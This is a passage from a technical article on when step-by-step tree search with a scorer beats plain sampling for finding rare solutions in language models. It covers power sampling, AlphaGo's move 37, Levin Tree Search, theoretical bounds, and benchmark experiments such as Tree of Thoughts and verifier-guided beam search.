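In the third row, the factor approaches its limit, but the solution is so rare that the search still almost never finds it. One sample is far more likely to contain the solution in the bottom row than the one in the second row. Stepwise search still finds the bottom row's solution less often, because it has a single hard step where eight candidates rarely include the right continuation. Stepwise search is therefore most useful when a solution is improbable because it takes many moderately unlikely choices.

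Reweighting also compounds the scorer's mistakes from step to step. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which two kinds of step are equally good but the scorer slightly overrates one of them. If it overrates that kind by 10% at each of 100 steps, a search that picks steps in proportion to their scores is about 105 times as likely as it should be to produce a text made only of that kind.

### Looking for the most probable text

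Likelihood beam search looks for the most probable text, so it usually moves away from unusual answers. But the most probable text can itself be rare. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.95 at each of 200 positions, the text made of those tokens appears about once in 28,500 samples, while likelihood beam search returns it every time. Usually that text contains no new answer, because many of the other samples give the same answer in slightly different words. The search finds a rare solution only if correct answers are rare as a group and one of them is still the most probable single text. That can happen when the model's wrong answers are spread over so many texts that each has a very low probability.

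In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested a less extreme version of the idea. Their target is the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole text to a power α above 1 and rescales the results to sum to one. This is a tilted distribution whose score is the logarithm of the model's own probability. With α = 4, a text that was ten times less probable than another becomes 10,000 times less probable. The ranking of texts never changes, so the method can't make an unusual text more probable than a more usual one. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), explains the rationale that continuations to which a model assigns higher probability also tend to be correct more often.

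Karan and Du prove that sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately, differs from sampling from the power distribution, which sharpens the distribution over whole texts. In an example adapted from theirs, a model can write four two-letter texts: ab with a probability of 0.4, and ba, bb and bc with 0.2 each. The first letter is b 60% of the time, and a temperature of 0.5 raises that to 69%. The power distribution with α = 2 squares the probability of each whole text, so a gets a weight of 0.16 and b gets 0.12, and the first letter is a 57% of the time. Power sampling can therefore favour an unlikely step if the model is confident about what follows it.

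Exact sampling from the power distribution would require adding up the probabilities of all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Their program picks a random position in a draft, has the model rewrite everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the new draft based on how probable the two drafts are. It builds the answer in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rewrites per block. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

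The table shows the share of problems that each method solved with one final answer. HumanEval is the set of programming problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, used here to train the model on graded answers to mathematics problems.

| Model and benchmark | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
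| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling improved on plain sampling by up to 52 percentage points without a checker, but low temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement in all four rows. Results over repeated samples are more relevant to rare solutions. On MATH500, power sampling with Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a higher pass@k than plain sampling at small k, but the two curves met at large k. Power sampling found on the first try solutions that plain sampling needed several tries to find, and there is no sign that it solved additional problems.

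Later work has mostly made the sampling faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that the power distribution differs from the model's mainly at a few points where the model is very uncertain about the next token, and they concentrate the rewriting there.

On harder problems the gains may disappear. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME. On the 30 problems from 2025, the method solved 13.75%, compared with 9.58% for standard sampling and 13.33% for greedy decoding. On 90 problems from earlier years, it did no better than standard sampling and slightly worse than greedy decoding. It also raised the share of outputs that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. A variant that rewrote text only at selected positions solved 24% of all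 120 problems within 16 samples, compared with 30% for standard sampling. The difference is seven problems on one small model, but it would be expected if favouring probable texts makes some rare solutions rarer.

### How Monte Carlo tree search uses the model's probabilities

A search with an outside evaluator can overrule the model's preferences, and Monte Carlo tree search does so gradually. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe the version in AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. A neural network trained on 30 million positions from human games gives every legal move a probability, called its prior. AlphaGo then runs many simulations from the current position. In each one it moves down the tree of possible games, and at every position it picks the move a with the highest value of

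Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

This is the PUCT rule. P(a) is the prior, N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that chose a at this position, N is the total for all moves there, Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that chose a, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, a second network estimates who is winning, and a fast program plays the game to the end. AlphaGo averages these two results into Q for every move along the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move that the most simulations chose.

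The second term of the formula is a bonus for moves that have a high prior or few simulations so far. A low prior delays a move without excluding it. For example, suppose c = 1 and untried moves start with Q = 0. If all moves look equally good, a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 gets its first simulation after about 10,000 simulations. If the best known move has Q = 0.1, it waits about a million simulations, because √N/10,000 has to exceed 0.1. Programmers sometimes adjust the priors so that such moves can be tried sooner. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the chess program Leela, which uses a similar search, adds random noise to the priors of the first move when it plays training games against itself.

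Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that this rule, which its designers devised by hand, approximately solves an optimisation problem. The share of simulations that each move receives stays close to the distribution that maximises the average Q minus a penalty for departing from the prior. That distribution is

π(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a)),

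where λ is the strength of the penalty and α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a reweighting of the prior, although it differs from the exponential tilt because the penalty measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The penalty weakens roughly as 1/√N, so the prior matters less and less as the simulations accumulate.

Once the search has found that a move is good, a low prior hardly limits how often the search chooses it. Suppose a position has 250 legal moves, and a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has a Q that is 0.1 higher than all the others. With c = 1 and 10,000 simulations, the formula gives that move a probability of 90%, about 9,000 times its prior. But the formula assumes that the Q values are already known. By the estimate above, the search could need up to a million simulations before it first tries the move and can estimate its value.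 Grill and colleagues also warn that a search tries some moves only after many simulations.

### AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee Sedol's move 78

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, one of whom thought it was a mistake. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, states on its website that the move "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", but doesn't explain what that figure measures.

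David Silver, who led the project, explained the figure in an interview reported in *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016). He had looked up AlphaGo's calculations after the game, and the figure was the program's estimate of the probability that a human would play the move. Silver added, "That's how it guides the moves it considers." The figure was therefore essentially the prior, not the probability that AlphaGo would choose the move. AlphaGo may not have used exactly this number as its prior in the match, because the earlier version covered by the published description adjusted the human-move probabilities with a temperature setting before using them.

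*Learning to Play* (2026) quotes a compatible account from Fan Hui, a professional player who also examined the data. He says that a few moves earlier AlphaGo had predicted it would play elsewhere, and that it found move 37 only after Lee's 36th move. He adds that its data indicated a human would hardly consider the move.

Lee won the fourth game with the help of his 78th move, which DeepMind also rates at 1 in 10,000. DeepMind doesn't explain this figure either, but it is probably another estimate of how likely a human was to play the move. If so, the low prior would have hindered AlphaGo's search, because the PUCT rule also governs how AlphaGo explores its opponent's replies and would have allocated few simulations to Lee's best move before he played it.

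If AlphaGo would choose move 37 every time it searched from that position, the search raised the move's probability about 10,000-fold over the prior. The true factor is uncertain because AlphaGo faced the position only once in the match. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the simulations might never have tried the move. It also argues that the move's high value must have come from the network that judges positions, which was trained on games AlphaGo played against itself. If so, that network supplied knowledge that the prior lacked.

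About 325 points on the board were still empty, so picking one at random would have produced move 37 about 30 times as often as sampling from AlphaGo's prior. The search could still find the move because it includes every legal move from the start, however low its prior. A tree search over a language model's steps can choose only among the few steps the model samples, and eight samples include a step with a probability of 1 in 10,000 only 0.08% of the time.

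## When does step-by-step search cost less than sampling whole answers?

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the proposer gets each step right with a probability of 0.1. A whole answer is then correct with a probability of 1 in 10 billion, so finding a solution takes about 10 billion samples on average. With a perfect step scorer, which recognises the right step as soon as the proposer generates it, each step takes about ten proposals, so the whole search takes about 100 proposed steps.

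Suppose instead that the proposer gets each of nine steps right half the time and the remaining step right only once in a million tries. Sampling then needs about 512 million whole answers. With the scorer, the nine easy steps take about 18 proposals in total, but the hard step still takes about a million.

In general, if the steps have probabilities q₁ to q_H, sampling takes 1/(q₁ × … × q_H) whole answers on average, while search with a perfect scorer takes 1/q₁ + … + 1/q_H step proposals. The hardest step contributes the most to this sum. For a given one-shot probability p and number of steps H, the sum is smallest when all the steps are equally hard, and it then equals H · (1/p)^(1/H). The table shows different ways of dividing a one-shot probability of roughly 1 in a million among the steps.

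| Steps in the solution | Whole answers needed on average | Step proposals needed with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step at 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 2 steps at 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 2,000 |
| 3 steps at 1 in 100 | 1 million | 300 |
| 6 steps at 1 in 10 | 1 million | 60 |
| 20 steps at 1 in 2 | 1.05 million | 40 |

The size of a step depends on how finely the scorer can evaluate the text. A step with a probability of 1 in a million may consist of ten tokens that each have a probability of about 1 in 4. Finding those tokens takes about 40 proposals if the scorer can detect after each one whether the text can still lead to a solution, but about a million if it can evaluate only the finished step. A step that depends on one very improbable token takes many proposals in both cases.

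### Branching without a scorer

The saving from step-by-step search comes entirely from the scorer. Without a scorer, a full tree with K branches at each of H levels contains K^H · p correct answers on average, where p is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. This is the same average as for K^H separate samples.

The tree still takes somewhat fewer steps, because answers that begin the same way share their first steps. With K = 2 and H = 10, it contains 1,024 finished answers and 2,046 steps, whereas 1,024 separate answers contain 10,240 steps. This saving can never exceed a factor of H.

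Sharing beginnings also bunches the successes together, because a wrong beginning makes every answer that grows from it wrong. Suppose each of the ten steps is right half the time. The tree and 1,024 separate samples both produce one correct answer on average, but the tree contains at least one only 26% of the time, compared with 63% for the separate samples. The tree's 2,046 steps would be enough for only about 205 separate answers, so for the same number of steps, branching alone raises the chance of success from 18% to 26%. With a perfect step scorer, search would solve the same problem with about 20 proposals.

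### A scorer that answers yes or no

In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that a step scorer can reduce the number of calls to the proposer. Their scorer accepts a partial answer exactly when some continuation would make it correct. In their example, the proposer writes D binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the only correct answer is all zeros. Each whole answer takes D calls, so sampling whole answers until one is correct takes 2^D · D calls on average. Checking every digit and redrawing the rejected ones takes 2D calls on average. For D = 20, sampling whole answers takes about 21 million calls, and checking each digit takes 40.

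The same researchers construct a task in which no algorithm can do much better than brute force. The answer must be a string that the proposer could generate and that contains an even number of ones. The proposer picks the first D − 1 digits at random. It then adds a final digit that makes the number of ones odd, unless the first D − 1 digits match one secret sequence, in which case it makes the number even. An algorithm learns nothing about the secret sequence until it tries that sequence.

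Botta and colleagues conclude that any algorithm needs at least 2^(D−1) calls on average. The constant factor looks slightly too high, since trying the beginnings in random order would find the secret one after about half as many calls, but the growth is still exponential. A single sample is correct with probability 1 in 2^(D−1), so even the best search improves little on plain sampling.

Their yes-or-no scorer would not help with this task. Every unfinished string can still be continued to an even number of ones, so the scorer would accept them all. A useful scorer would have to contain the secret, because it would need to recognise the beginnings that this particular proposer can finish correctly.

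Botta and colleagues also ran experiments with trained, imperfect scorers. When the scorer rejects a partial text, their program erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable tokens, and continues sampling. They first tried this on a small model that they had trained to write correctly nested brackets. Ordinary sampling correctly completed 33% of the strings from beginnings where the model had made mistakes. Letting the program backtrack up to four times, by six tokens each time, raised this to 92%. On 10,000 new prompts of an unusual kind, backtracking by four tokens reduced errors from 240 to 179.

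The researchers then asked CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter code model, to write 800 test cases for a Python function that adds an item to a list. With backtracking, 71% of the requested cases were correct and distinct, compared with 66% for the best ordinary sampling settings. A perfect, hand-written scorer reached only 72%, and the researchers suspect that the proposer had become the bottleneck. These experiments don't test whether a scorer can find rare solutions, because the program replaces erased tokens with the most probable ones and so corrects mistakes with text the model was already likely to produce.

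### How much a single step improves the odds

Most problems have more than one correct answer, so the probabilities along a single path don't fully describe a problem's difficulty. Rohatgi and colleagues measure difficulty with two *coverage coefficients*, which compare the proposer with a target distribution, such as the proposer's output restricted to correct answers. The sequence-level coefficient is the largest ratio, over all whole answers, of an answer's probability under the target to its probability under the proposer. The action-level coefficient is the largest such ratio for any single step, given the steps before it.

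Sampling whole answers until one is accepted takes time proportional to the sequence-level coefficient. Choosing step by step with exact step scores takes time roughly proportional to the action-level coefficient times the number of steps. The action-level coefficient is never larger than the sequence-level one, and it can be exponentially smaller.

When a checker passes or fails finished answers, both coefficients can be written in terms of V, the chance that the proposer ends with a correct answer when it continues from a given partial one. V equals p before any steps and 1 at a correct finished answer. The sequence-level coefficient is therefore 1/p, and the ratio for a single step is V after the step divided by V before it. Along any path to a correct answer, these ratios multiply to 1/p.

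In a problem with many solutions, a step is therefore hard if it greatly raises the chance of a correct answer. If a certain lemma raises the chance of finishing a proof from 1 in a million to 1 in 2, its ratio is 500,000, and the action-level coefficient is at least that large. If no step more than doubles the chance, the coefficient is at most 2, however small p is. The coefficient can overstate the computation a search needs. It is a maximum over all partial answers that can lead to a correct one, so it includes hard steps on routes that a search could abandon for an easier one.

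### Levin Tree Search

A search without a step scorer can still use the model's own probabilities to decide where to look next. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, developed such a method, called Levin Tree Search, for puzzles in which every position has a fixed list of possible moves. The program repeatedly picks the unexplored partial solution with the lowest value of

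depth / path probability,

and adds all its continuations to the list of candidates. The depth is the number of steps so far, and the path probability is the product of their probabilities.

Dividing depth by probability prevents a failure that can occur when the program ranks partial solutions by probability alone. If half the total probability belongs to an endless path on which each further step is certain, a program that always extends the most probable path will follow it forever and never reach a solution whose probability is below one half. A language model stuck repeating a sentence behaves much like this. Levin Tree Search eventually turns to other branches because the ratio grows with the path's depth.

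Orseau and colleagues prove that the program reaches a solution after exploring at most d/π partial solutions, where d is the solution's depth and π is its path probability. If there are several solutions, the smallest d/π sets the limit. This limit holds because, when the program reaches a solution whose d/π is c, every path it has explored has a d/π of at most c, so each path's depth is at most c times its probability. The probabilities of separate paths add up to at most one, so their depths add up to at most c, and the program can't have explored more than c partial solutions.

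This guarantee is no better in order of magnitude than the expected number of steps in plain sampling. For ten steps with a probability of 0.1 each, the bound is 10/10^(−10), or 100 billion partial solutions. Sampling takes an average of 10 billion whole answers of ten steps each, which is also 100 billion steps. The search may save somewhat more than the bound implies, because it never explores the same path twice. In a tree with two equally likely options at every step and one solution at depth 20, Levin Tree Search explores about 2 million partial solutions, while sampling generates about 21 million steps. This tenfold saving is about what you get in a full tree by generating the steps that answers share only once.

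Sampling is better when many improbable texts are correct. The average number of steps it takes depends on their combined probability, whereas the upper bound for Levin Tree Search depends on the best single one. If a ten-step proof can be written in a thousand ways, each with a probability of 1 in a million, sampling takes about 10,000 steps on average, while the bound for Levin Tree Search is 10 million.

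*Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, by contrast, gives a lower bound on the method's cost. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) proves that the number of partial solutions with a cost no higher than the target's is at least

((d/π)/D − 1) / (A − 1),

where A is the number of possible moves at each position and D is one more than the average depth of the paths explored. In a binary tree with equally likely moves, this nearly matches the true count. The upper bound is therefore close to the real cost when there are few moves to choose from. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the lower bound is about 100,000 times weaker and leaves more room for a saving.

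The method can't list every continuation of a language model's text, so Pendurkar and Sharon have the model sample three reasoning steps after each partial answer. The guarantee then holds only within the sampled tree. It covers wrong answers as well as right ones, because the program stops at the first finished answer it reaches. The program also expands each partial answer only once, so if the three samples miss the right step, a larger budget won't help it find the solution along that route, though sampling whole answers would eventually find it.

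Pendurkar and Sharon compared their method with a depth-first search that extends the best-rated branch first. They set the budget high enough for depth-first search to reach a finished answer on every problem. In Blocksworld, a program must plan how to rearrange a stack of blocks. PrOntoQA consists of logic questions.

| Problems, with Llama 3.1 8B | Levin Tree Search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
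| Blocksworld, 2 steps | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Blocksworld, 6 steps | 17.8% | 9.2% |
| Blocksworld, 12 steps | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| PrOntoQA | 70.4% | 49.0% |

With the weakest model tested, which has a billion parameters, both methods solved 8.9% of the two-step Blocksworld problems. Part of the advantage comes from using the model's probabilities instead of separate calls to judge each step. Those calls doubled the computation per step for depth-first search on these two tasks. Pendurkar and Sharon didn't compare against repeated sampling, so we can't tell from their results whether building the tree was worthwhile.

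### Recognising progress partway

Even an unreliable sign of progress can greatly reduce the search needed. In *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) give the example of a binary tree with 100 levels and a single solution at the bottom. Halfway down, a thousand partial solutions carry a visible clue, but only one of them leads to the solution.

A search without using the clues has to look through about 2^100, or 10^30, possibilities. A search that first finds all the clues and then searches below each one visits at most about 1,001 × 2^51, or 2 × 10^18, partial solutions. It visits fewer because it covers 50 levels at a time instead of 100, so the counts for the two stages again add instead of multiplying. Ordinary Levin Tree Search can't use the clues, and in the worst case it still visits at least 2^99 partial solutions.

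Orseau and colleagues therefore propose a version that in effect starts a new search from every partial solution it visits. A *rerooter* gives each search a weight, and the program divides its effort in proportion to the weights. If the ordinary method takes time T, the new one takes time of order q · T^(1/q) in the best case, where q is the number of useful restarting points. The time for equally hard steps with a perfect scorer has the same form. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026) gives a bound on the method's search time that depends on the most difficult stretch between two restarting points and on the share of effort the program devotes to it.

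False clues add a measurable amount of work to a search. Suppose a binary tree has q clues, counting its starting point, and each later clue lies at most a levels below an earlier one. If the solution is equally likely to be anywhere within a levels below a clue, any algorithm must visit at least (q + 1) · 2^(a−1) partial solutions on average. Doubling the number of clues roughly doubles this minimum, and so does allowing one more level between them. A scorer that wrongly accepts many steps can therefore still be useful if it accepts correct steps often enough to keep the gaps between clues short.

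The researchers suggest several possible sources of clues, such as proving a lemma that looks helpful, satisfying a difficult constraint or completing a subtask. In their example, though, every route to the solution passes through a clue. If a problem has a single hard step with no recognisable progress inside it, the search has to get through a long stretch without clues by brute force.

### A lower bound for sampling whole answers

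*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves that, in one setting, no algorithm without a step scorer can avoid work that scales with the product, even by learning from the scores of finished answers. The algorithm may ask for the rewards of answers it chooses, and must learn a distribution over answers that almost maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The candidate distributions are *linear softmax policies*, which multiply the original probability of each answer by an exponential of a weighted sum of d features. The best distribution is one of these policies.

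The algorithm doesn't know the original model or the features in advance. It can only request whole answers, drawn from the original model or from any other distribution in the family, and it sees the features of each answer it receives. The weights have a total length of at most 1, and rewards differ by at most 1. In the worst case, the algorithm must either ask for the rewards of at least an eighth of the number of all possible answers or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

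min(e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C),

where C is an upper limit on the sequence-level coverage coefficient.

The proof uses a problem with one hidden good answer, which the original model rarely produces. The algorithm can draw about C samples until the answer turns up, or it can try settings of the weights until one makes the answer likely. The number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of features. With β = 0.05 and 8,000 features, the first two terms are each about 22,000, so the algorithm needs the smaller of C and 22,000 samples, up to a constant factor.

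This bound applies to a specially constructed problem and to algorithms that sample whole answers. Foster and colleagues also consider algorithms that can request the next token after any partial answer they choose. If the best distribution also has the linear softmax form at every token, the number of samples their algorithm needs is polynomial in the token-level coverage coefficient and other features of the problem. The algorithm works backwards from the last token to the first and uses the rewards of finished answers to learn which continuations lead to high rewards at each position, in effect learning a step scorer.

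This result depends heavily on the assumption about the token-level form, which can fail even for a simple reward, such as one that is linear in the features. Without such structure, an algorithm that can continue any partial answer can still need exponentially many calls, as in Botta and colleagues' secret-beginning example. Foster and colleagues describe their token-level result as a proof of concept, with much worse polynomial factors than their method for whole answers.

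### What a step scorer must know

To find a rare solution with little compute, step-by-step search needs a scorer that can identify a good step long before there is a finished answer to check. This is easy for some tasks. For example, a program can determine whether a string of brackets can still be completed to a given length by checking the nesting so far and counting the brackets still open.

For other tasks, perfect step scores are as hard to compute as the solution itself. Botta and colleagues use a form of the knapsack problem where the task is to select numbers from a list of whole numbers so that they add up exactly to a given total. Checking a proposed selection takes only addition, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

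A perfect yes-or-no scorer would make finding a correct selection trivial. For each number in turn, a program would use the scorer to check whether the selection can still be completed with that number included, and with it left out. With D numbers, that takes at most 2D checks. A fast perfect scorer for the knapsack problem would therefore make it possible to solve the problem quickly.

By the same argument, the proposer is almost irrelevant when the scorer is perfect. Botta and colleagues note that a program with such a scorer can try every token at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, finding a 1,000-token answer would take at most 100 million calls to the scorer, however unlikely the model is to produce that answer.

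A yes-or-no scorer can also accept a partial answer that the proposer will almost never finish. Rohatgi and colleagues instead use the *value function*, which for a pass-or-fail checker is the chance V that the proposer finishes correctly from a given point. They note that it is typically intractable to compute exactly but can sometimes be approximated.

The search can estimate V by having the proposer finish the partial answer many times and counting the successes, but for a rare solution this takes as much sampling as generating whole answers. In the example with ten steps at a probability of 0.1 each, the proposer finishes correctly only once in a billion tries even after the right first step, so telling that step apart from a wrong one takes about a billion completions. The search has to test about ten candidates to find the right one, which brings the total to 10 billion completions,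 as many as sampling whole answers takes. The first success is also a complete solution, so the search no longer needs the score once it has identified the right step.

Step-by-step search saves computation only if the scorer can get its information with less computation, for example from the rules of the task or from training on other problems. Researchers commonly train scorers to predict the outcomes of many sampled completions, and these scorers make errors that can build up over a long answer. Botta and colleagues expect a scorer's accuracy to depend on how much a partial answer differs from the scorer's training data. This is a particular problem for rare solutions, because the proposer seldom generates examples that could teach a scorer to recognise them. If the probability p that a sampled answer is correct is 1 in a million, 100,000 samples include a correct answer only about 10%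 of the time.

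## Does tree search beat sampling in experiments?

Real step scorers make mistakes, so searches save less than a perfect scorer would allow, and only experiments can show how much less.

A fair experiment runs search and sampling on the same model, with the same computing budget and the same standard of success. Budgets are easy to mismatch. A search that keeps one path and tries eight continuations at every step finishes a single answer, but it generates about as much text as eight whole answers. Counting only finished answers therefore understates the text this search generates by a factor of about eight. Counting generated tokens fixes this, but still leaves out the computation used to score the continuations.

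When a task has an outcome checker, the right standard of success is coverage. Without a checker, each method has to return a single answer, so the result also depends on how well the method selects it.

### Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) published an early result in favour of search. They tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four given numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A solution takes three steps, each combining two numbers into one. Their program runs a scored beam search in which GPT-4 both proposes and scores the steps. It prompts GPT-4 to list possible next steps, then to label the remaining numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" according to whether they can still make 24. It keeps the partial answers with the best labels and continues from those.

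| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Best of 100 samples, answer only | 33% |
| Best of 100 samples, with written reasoning | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one partial answer | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five partial answers | 74% |

The fair comparison is between 74% for tree search and 49% for the best of 100 samples, because a simple program can check which expressions equal 24. Comparisons with weaker baselines exaggerate the advantage of tree search. For example, *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) reports that a majority vote over 100 samples with written reasoning solves only 9%.

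The amounts of computation are harder to compare. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that search takes more computation than sampling. *Algorithm of Thoughts* counts 42,100 prompt tokens and 4,620 generated tokens per problem for the hundred samples. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) gives an average of 19,200 tokens for Tree of Thoughts, including prompts. By these totals, sampling uses more than twice as many tokens as search. But the hundred samples all use the same prompt of about 420 tokens, and a system that processes it only once would need about 5,000 tokens, a quarter of the figure for search. The lead of 25 percentage points is large, but the two methods didn't use equal amounts of computation.

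The game also suits search unusually well. There are at most 36 possible first steps, 18 second steps and 6 third steps, and an ordinary program can try all 3,888 sequences in a fraction of a second. After two steps only two numbers are left, so the scorer has at most six results to check, which makes partial answers much easier to judge than in most problems.

In later work, Azarmehr and colleagues prove that a search never needs a wide tree if it knows how many more steps each partial answer will take on average. The fastest method is then to keep only the best partial answer, sample next steps from it until one is better, and continue from there. The resulting tree has a central path with short side branches. A variant that relies on estimates instead solved 81% of the Game of 24 problems, using 15,300 tokens on average. That result is the better of two runs, and the experiment only compares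 one search with another, so it doesn't show how either would perform against sampling.

The theorem helps explain the results of Yao and colleagues. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% of problems when it kept one partial answer and 74% when it kept five. Keeping more than one would not have helped if the scores had been perfect. Some of the gain probably came from problems where the scorer ranked a dead end first but ranked a good partial answer high enough to be kept.

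Tree search helped a smaller model less. In *TSLM*, Llama-3-8B was trained on worked solutions to the game, and a single answer was then right 17% of the time. Tree of Thoughts reached 32% in the paper's main results table, counting a success if any of its first 100 finished answers was right. The paper gives no figure for 100 plain samples, so the improvement may come only from having more tries.

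### Scored beam search at larger budgets

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested how tree search compares with sampling as both use more compute. They used two open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and MATH. They first trained both models to propose solutions, using examples from the benchmarks' training sets, then trained copies of the resulting models to score steps.

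The experiments compared two kinds of scorer. The *value model* estimates the chance that a partial answer will lead to the correct result. It was trained on 50 sampled solutions to each GSM8K training problem and 100 to each MATH problem, labelled only by whether the final result was right. The *process reward model* predicts whether each step is correct, and was trained on a public data set with labels for individual steps.

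Yu and colleagues tested a beam search that generates eight candidate next steps for each path it keeps, scores the candidates from all paths together, and keeps the best ones. They varied the number of paths from 1 to 32 and compared the coverage of the completed paths with that of an equal number of plain samples, averaged over three runs.

With one completed answer, search was far ahead of sampling, leading by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K with the process reward model. Sampling was ahead at 16 completed answers and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, sampling overtook search with the value model at four completed answers and led by about 20 points at 32. The same reversal occurred with both language models and both scorers.

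MATH has five difficulty levels. The table shows how many percentage points search with DeepSeekMath scored above (+) or below (−) sampling. For each of the last two rows, the researchers left that level out of the training data for both the proposer and the scorer.

| MATH level | Value model, 1 path | Value model, 32 paths | Process reward model, 1 path | Process reward model, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
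| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

In this experiment, search with one path helped little on the hardest level, and with 32 paths its losses were far greater on the hard levels than on the easy ones. Yet search should be most useful on hard problems, where a single sample seldom succeeds. Leaving a level out of the training data increased the losses, mostly for the value model.

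These budgets also favored search. Yu and colleagues matched the two methods on the number of completed answers, but search generates eight candidates for each step of each path, so 32 paths take about as much text as 256 plain samples. Matching on tokens might remove even search's early lead. On MATH, four samples already had higher coverage than four paths chosen with the value model, and four paths presumably solve at least as many problems as one. One path takes about as much text as eight samples, so for the same amount of text, sampling probably leads from the start on MATH, provided that a checker can pick out the correct answer.

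### Where the search lost its way

A search can fail because the proposer never generates a good next step, or because the scorer discards the good ones. To separate these causes, Yu and colleagues analysed searches that used the value model to keep 8 of 64 candidates at each step. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark, the proposer had generated at least one valid partial answer, but the scorer had discarded every valid one.

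The researchers counted a partial answer as valid if the proposer could complete it correctly at least once in a few tries, 4 on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. This test usually misses the beginning of a rare solution. If the proposer completes a beginning correctly once in 1,000 tries, the chance that at least one of 16 tries succeeds is only 1.6%, so the researchers will usually attribute the failure to the proposer. The figures of 77% to 89% therefore apply to solutions that the model could complete fairly easily from a correct beginning. For rarer solutions, the proposer may cause a larger share of the failures.

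Yu and colleagues examined the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the proposer found a valid first step on more problems, but the number of problems on which the scorer kept a valid step rose only slightly, levelled off or even fell. The scorer also failed most often at steps where few candidates were valid, which is the normal situation when a solution is rare.

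The program kept a valid candidate more often when it relied less on the scorer, choosing at random with better odds for higher scores. The improvement was about 2 percentage points on GSM8K and up to 12 on the MATH levels left out of training. On level 5, one of the left-out levels, the best setting was the one closest to ignoring the scores. The researchers measured only how often a selection step kept a valid candidate, so we don't know how many more problems the search would have solved.

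They also didn't test scorers that were larger or had more training data, which might make fewer mistakes. Their results show that a scorer the same size as the proposer, trained mostly on the proposer's typical output or on public data of similar quality, can make search worse than sampling.

### Choosing a single answer

Plain sampling did well in that experiment partly because any correct answer among the samples counted. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested the case without a checker, where the scorer also chooses the final answer. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a process reward model from the same developer, on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy across the sets and the total amount of generated text.

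| Method | Average accuracy | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 samples | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Best of 8 samples | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step, one path | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Scored beam search, 4 paths | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |

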